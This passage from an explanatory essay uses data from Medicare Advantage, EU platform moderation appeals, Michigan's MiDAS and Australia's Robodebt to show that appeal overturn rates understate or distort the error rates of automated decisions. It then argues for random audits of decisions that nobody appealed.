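Some of the best data come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for expensive care such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of those they appealed.

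0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of denials, or roughly 380,000. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate those from requests that only staff reviewed.

The appeal rate and the success rate of appeals both vary a great deal between insurers. Patients of Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, so appeals reversed less than 1% of Kaiser's denials. At CVS Health, patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials.

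KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the 2025 overturn rate at 67% for appeals of non-urgent requests denied by the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Insurers now have to publish that rate but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the share of all denials reversed. The drop from 80.7% may be partly due to a change in method, because KFF weighted the newer figures by each insurer's enrolment.

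### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

Doctors decide which denials to appeal and have more reason to appeal the ones they expect to win, so an overturn rate of 80.7% doesn't mean that insurers got 80.7% of all their denials wrong.

Without information about the other denials, the error rate could be almost anything. Suppose every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. If all the unappealed denials were right too, the error rate was 9.3%. If they were all wrong, it was 9.3% + 88.5% = 97.8%. In general, if a share *a* of decisions is appealed and reviewers overturn a share *v* of those, the error rate lies between

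a × v and a × v + (1 − a)

There is some evidence that many unappealed denials would have been overturned on appeal. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that patients and doctors appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers still overturned more than 80% of the denials they appealed. If people had already been appealing nearly all the winnable cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have lowered the overturn rate sharply. This evidence is weak, though, because the mix of requests may have changed over those years.

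The overturn rate also depends on the appeals procedure. In 2025 it was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (privately run insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. The other two programmes don't have this step. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to review appeals more carefully. A higher overturn rate may therefore reflect better review of appeals rather than worse initial decisions.

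### What a random sample of denials found

The same inspectors measured the error rate directly in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). Doctors and coding experts examined 247 randomly chosen denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. The inspectors estimated that 13.3% of denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a plausible range of 8.9% to 19.3%. Reviewing these files narrowed the range of possible error rates from nearly 90 percentage points to about ten.

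The inspectors estimated that in 2.8% of denials, the request had met the rules and the insurer reversed its decision within three months. That is about a fifth of the wrong denials (2.8 ÷ 13.3), although the estimate rests on few cases. Most of the reversals followed an appeal, and in the sample insurers reversed every wrong denial that somebody had appealed. The main weakness was therefore that most wrong denials never reached reviewers, rather than how reviewers decided the cases they saw.

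Only 13% of denials were wrong, yet insurers overturn over 80% of those they reconsider. Selection explains part of the gap. New evidence probably explains another part, because a doctor can win an appeal by sending a test result that the first request left out. Such a denial was reasonable given the file the insurer had, just as the block on the potter's shop was reasonable given the marketplace's logs. It counts as a mistake only if the decision is judged against the facts rather than against that file.

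Under the formula, a successful appeal counts as a correction even if it comes late. In one case counted this way, a patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that the inspectors' doctors thought the original request had justified.

### Appeals against social media platforms

Platforms that moderate users' posts handle far more appeals than insurers do. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Maynard calculated from the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 that they reversed the original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints in that period and published no outcomes.

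These rates are well below the insurers' 80.7%, but that doesn't mean platforms' original decisions are more accurate. Appealing a deleted post usually takes a user less effort than assembling a medical file takes a doctor, so platforms probably receive more weak appeals.

Users who lose an appeal, or who never hear back, can go to an outside body. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026, and an overturn rate of about three quarters in cases where staff could see the content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of outcomes for the year to March 2026.

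| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Staff reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| User won by default because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The overturn rate is 59% for reviewed cases alone and 88% with defaults included. A default means that the platform didn't cooperate, but its decision may still have been right.

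Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150 of them. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those it reviewed. People who have lost an entire account, as the potter did, are therefore the least likely to get a real review from the centre.

Winning may also change nothing, because platforms don't have to follow these decisions. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, give figures from User Rights, a similar body in Berlin where two of them work. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok but in fewer than 7% at Meta's platforms. For outside appeals, the formula needs a third factor:

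**share appealed × overturn rate × share carried out**

### Who doesn't appeal

The people with the strongest cases don't always appeal. Traditional Medicare, the version the government runs itself, requires advance approval for only a few kinds of service. The last column is calculated from KFF's appeal figures for 2022.

| Denied service | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Share of denials reversed |
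|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance trips | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment, such as powered wheelchairs | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals over equipment succeeded more than twice as often as the others, but very few were filed. Ambulance companies may appeal more often because they stand to lose a whole series of trips for the same patient, which makes an appeal worth their staff's time. Equipment suppliers may also prefer to send a corrected request instead of appealing. An organisation that used the number of appeals to decide where to look for errors would look at ambulances first.

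Some people don't appeal because they don't know about the decision. Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of benefit claimants of fraud, and the state's auditor found that many of them had never been notified (Michigan Public, 2016). Those who were notified had 30 days to respond.

Others give up on the form or send it to the wrong place. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of them because the dispute fell outside the law. In December 2026 Meta promised simpler channels for reporting content and challenging moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. About a year earlier, the Commission had found the reporting channels too complicated. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich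 nach*, points out that the promise does not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

People also appeal more when others help them. Appeals Centre Europe received more disputes in March 2026 than in any other month covered by that year's report, which it attributes to the involvement of user groups. People without such a group, or without the time and language skills to write an appeal, probably file less often. The counts don't record income or education, so they can't be used to measure the difference.

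### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan is unusual because the state eventually reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Its automated system, MiDAS, began deciding unemployment-benefit cases in October 2013. Claimants it found guilty of fraud could face penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, and the state could take the money from their wages or tax refunds. In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the system make fraud findings on its own.

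*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the agency's review. The appeal overturn rate in the first row comes from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal.

| Type of case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | about 92% |
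| Not appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Claimants had appealed 7.3% of the findings, and appeals reversed about 6.7% of all findings (0.073 × 0.92). The review then reversed about 44,100 more. In total, about 72% of the fraud findings were wrong, and appeals had corrected only about 9% of the wrong ones. The auditor's 8% may cover a slightly different set of cases, but this hardly matters, because appeals would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings even if every appeal had succeeded.

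The appeals data alone were consistent with anywhere from 7% to 99% of the findings being wrong. Using the 92% overturn rate as an estimate would have overstated the true share by about 20 percentage points. Assuming that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty would have given an estimate of 7%, which is much further from the truth.

Most of the findings the agency reversed were wrong only about intent, since the people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 93% figure often cited in accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier review, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that looked at only some of the cases.

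The appeals had given early warning of problems with the system. Government Technology reports that many judges mentioned problems with its data in their decisions, and that one blamed a "glitch" in April 2014, 16 months before the automated findings stopped. The backlog of benefit appeals of all kinds grew to more than 26,000 cases by April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The people affected waited almost nine years for a legal settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

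### Robodebt and the tribunal

Australia's government repeatedly lost appeals over its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, but carried on with it. To find welfare overpayments, software took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. They earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing while claiming. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income while they were on benefits. People then had to disprove such debts, often with payslips from years earlier.

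In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that such an average wasn't enough to prove a debt, and he decided several more cases the same way. The government didn't appeal his rulings, so no higher body settled the question, and the government kept using averages against everyone else. The tribunal didn't normally publish decisions at that level, which made it hard for other people with similar debts to learn that the argument worked.

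The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. It conceded a test case in the Federal Court the same month. In 2020 it agreed to repay about 470,000 debts. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The appeals worked as intended for the people whose cases Carney heard. But nobody with the power to stop the averaging treated his rulings as evidence that the other debts might also be wrong.

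### Correcting the system as well as the case

An organisation can learn more from each reversal by recording why the original decision was wrong. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did this partway through its review of fraud determinations, for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The remedies in the last column are suggestions.

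| Reason for the reversal | Share | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Drop the rule and reopen every case that used it |
| Staff reached the claimant and got new information | 15% | Contact people before deciding |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Recheck a case whenever a document comes in |
| The claimant hadn't been overpaid | 5% | Have software block a fraud finding where no overpayment exists |
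| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% | Read the ruling and look for similar cases |

Averaging wages, much the same mistake as in Robodebt, caused 72% of these reversals. It had produced about 5,000 wrong or unproven fraud findings in this group alone. Retraining staff or adding reviewers would have done little to prevent them, because anyone who applied the rule correctly would have reached the same result. The 72% includes cases in which the employer never supplied weekly wages, so some of those claimants may have worked while claiming, though no one could show it.

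Once the cause of a mistake is known, software can search for other decisions that share it. The federal inspectors' audit included a $108 physical therapy claim that an insurer had refused because its system picked the wrong tax number for the clinic. The insurer traced the fault and found that it might have affected 163 other claims. It paid the $108 and began work on an automated fix. If it had only paid the claim, the other clinics would each have had to discover and dispute the problem.

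The organisation should then reopen similar decisions without waiting for people to appeal. This is expensive, but it reaches the people who never received a notice. After its full review, Michigan's agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

The last step is to change the rule or model. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use patterns in reversals to rewrite policies they apply inconsistently, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and retrain moderators. Such changes may need some care, because loosening a bot detector's threshold would spare some honest sellers but also let more bots through.

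Reversals also have to reach someone who can act on them. The staff who handle appeals often can't change the model, and the engineers who can change it may never see an appeal. An organisation could require a named manager to respond in writing whenever a tribunal finds a rule invalid, and suspend the rule until the manager responds.

### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

To learn its error rate, an organisation has to examine a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose a marketplace blocks 10,000 sellers' accounts in a year. If 800 sellers appeal and 480 win, the overturn rate is 60%, but the error rate across all the blocks could be anywhere from 4.8% to 96.8%, depending on how many of the 9,200 unappealed blocks were mistakes.

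The marketplace now reviews a random sample of 400 of the 9,200 unappealed blocks and finds that 40, or 10%, were wrong. That suggests about 920 wrong blocks among the 9,200. Adding the 480 found through appeals gives 1,400, so the overall error rate is about 14%, with a plausible range of 11% to 17%. Appeals had corrected about a third of the wrong blocks. At the £15 per review assumed earlier, the audit costs £6,000.

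Like reviewers of appeals, auditors need more than the original file. They have to ask the seller for an explanation, as Michigan's staff did with claimants. Some people won't reply, and the organisation shouldn't treat their silence as guilt. It can report the result twice, counting every non-reply first as a correct decision and then as an error.

A separate sample should cover accounts that the detector did not flag, to find the bots it missed. The European Commission explains that platforms in the EU already have to publish an error rate for their automated moderation. That rate would be much more informative than an overturn rate if platforms measured it on random samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts.

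An announced audit can also prompt people to check their own work. A few insurers in the federal audit found mistakes while preparing the files and reversed those denials before the inspectors looked at them.

### Retraining on appeals alone

Feeding reversals straight back into the model as corrected examples can make it less fair, because the examples come only from people who appealed. Suppose a fraud detector makes 200 wrong blocks in every 1,000 for both established and new sellers. Honest established sellers appeal 40% of the time and honest new sellers 10%, while 5% of real fraudsters in each group appeal and lose.

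| | Established sellers | New sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong blocks appealed | 80 | 20 |
| Correct blocks appealed | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent error rate, appealed cases only | 67% | 33% |
| Apparent error rate, if every unappealed block counts as correct | 8% | 2% |
| True error rate | 20% | 20% |

If engineers train only on the appealed cases, blocks on established sellers will appear to be wrong twice as often as blocks on new ones. If they add the unappealed blocks and label them all as correct, blocks on established sellers will appear to be wrong four times as often. Either way, the retrained detector will tend to become more lenient with established sellers than with new ones. New sellers may then face relatively more wrong blocks, still appeal few of them, and supply even less of the next round of training data.

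A random audit can remove this bias. If auditors examine one in 20 of the unappealed blocks, they should find about six errors among 44 established sellers and nine among 47 new ones. Each audited case represents 20 unappealed blocks, so engineers can multiply these counts by 20 to get 120 errors for established sellers and 180 for new ones. Adding the errors found through appeals, 80 for established sellers and 20 for new ones, brings both totals to 200, the true figure.

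With so few audited cases, the estimate for a single year could easily be off by half, so a marketplace would need to audit more cases before retraining its detector on them. It should also keep some audited cases out of the training data and use them to test the retrained detector. Otherwise, the marketplace might learn only that the detector now handles the old complaints correctly.
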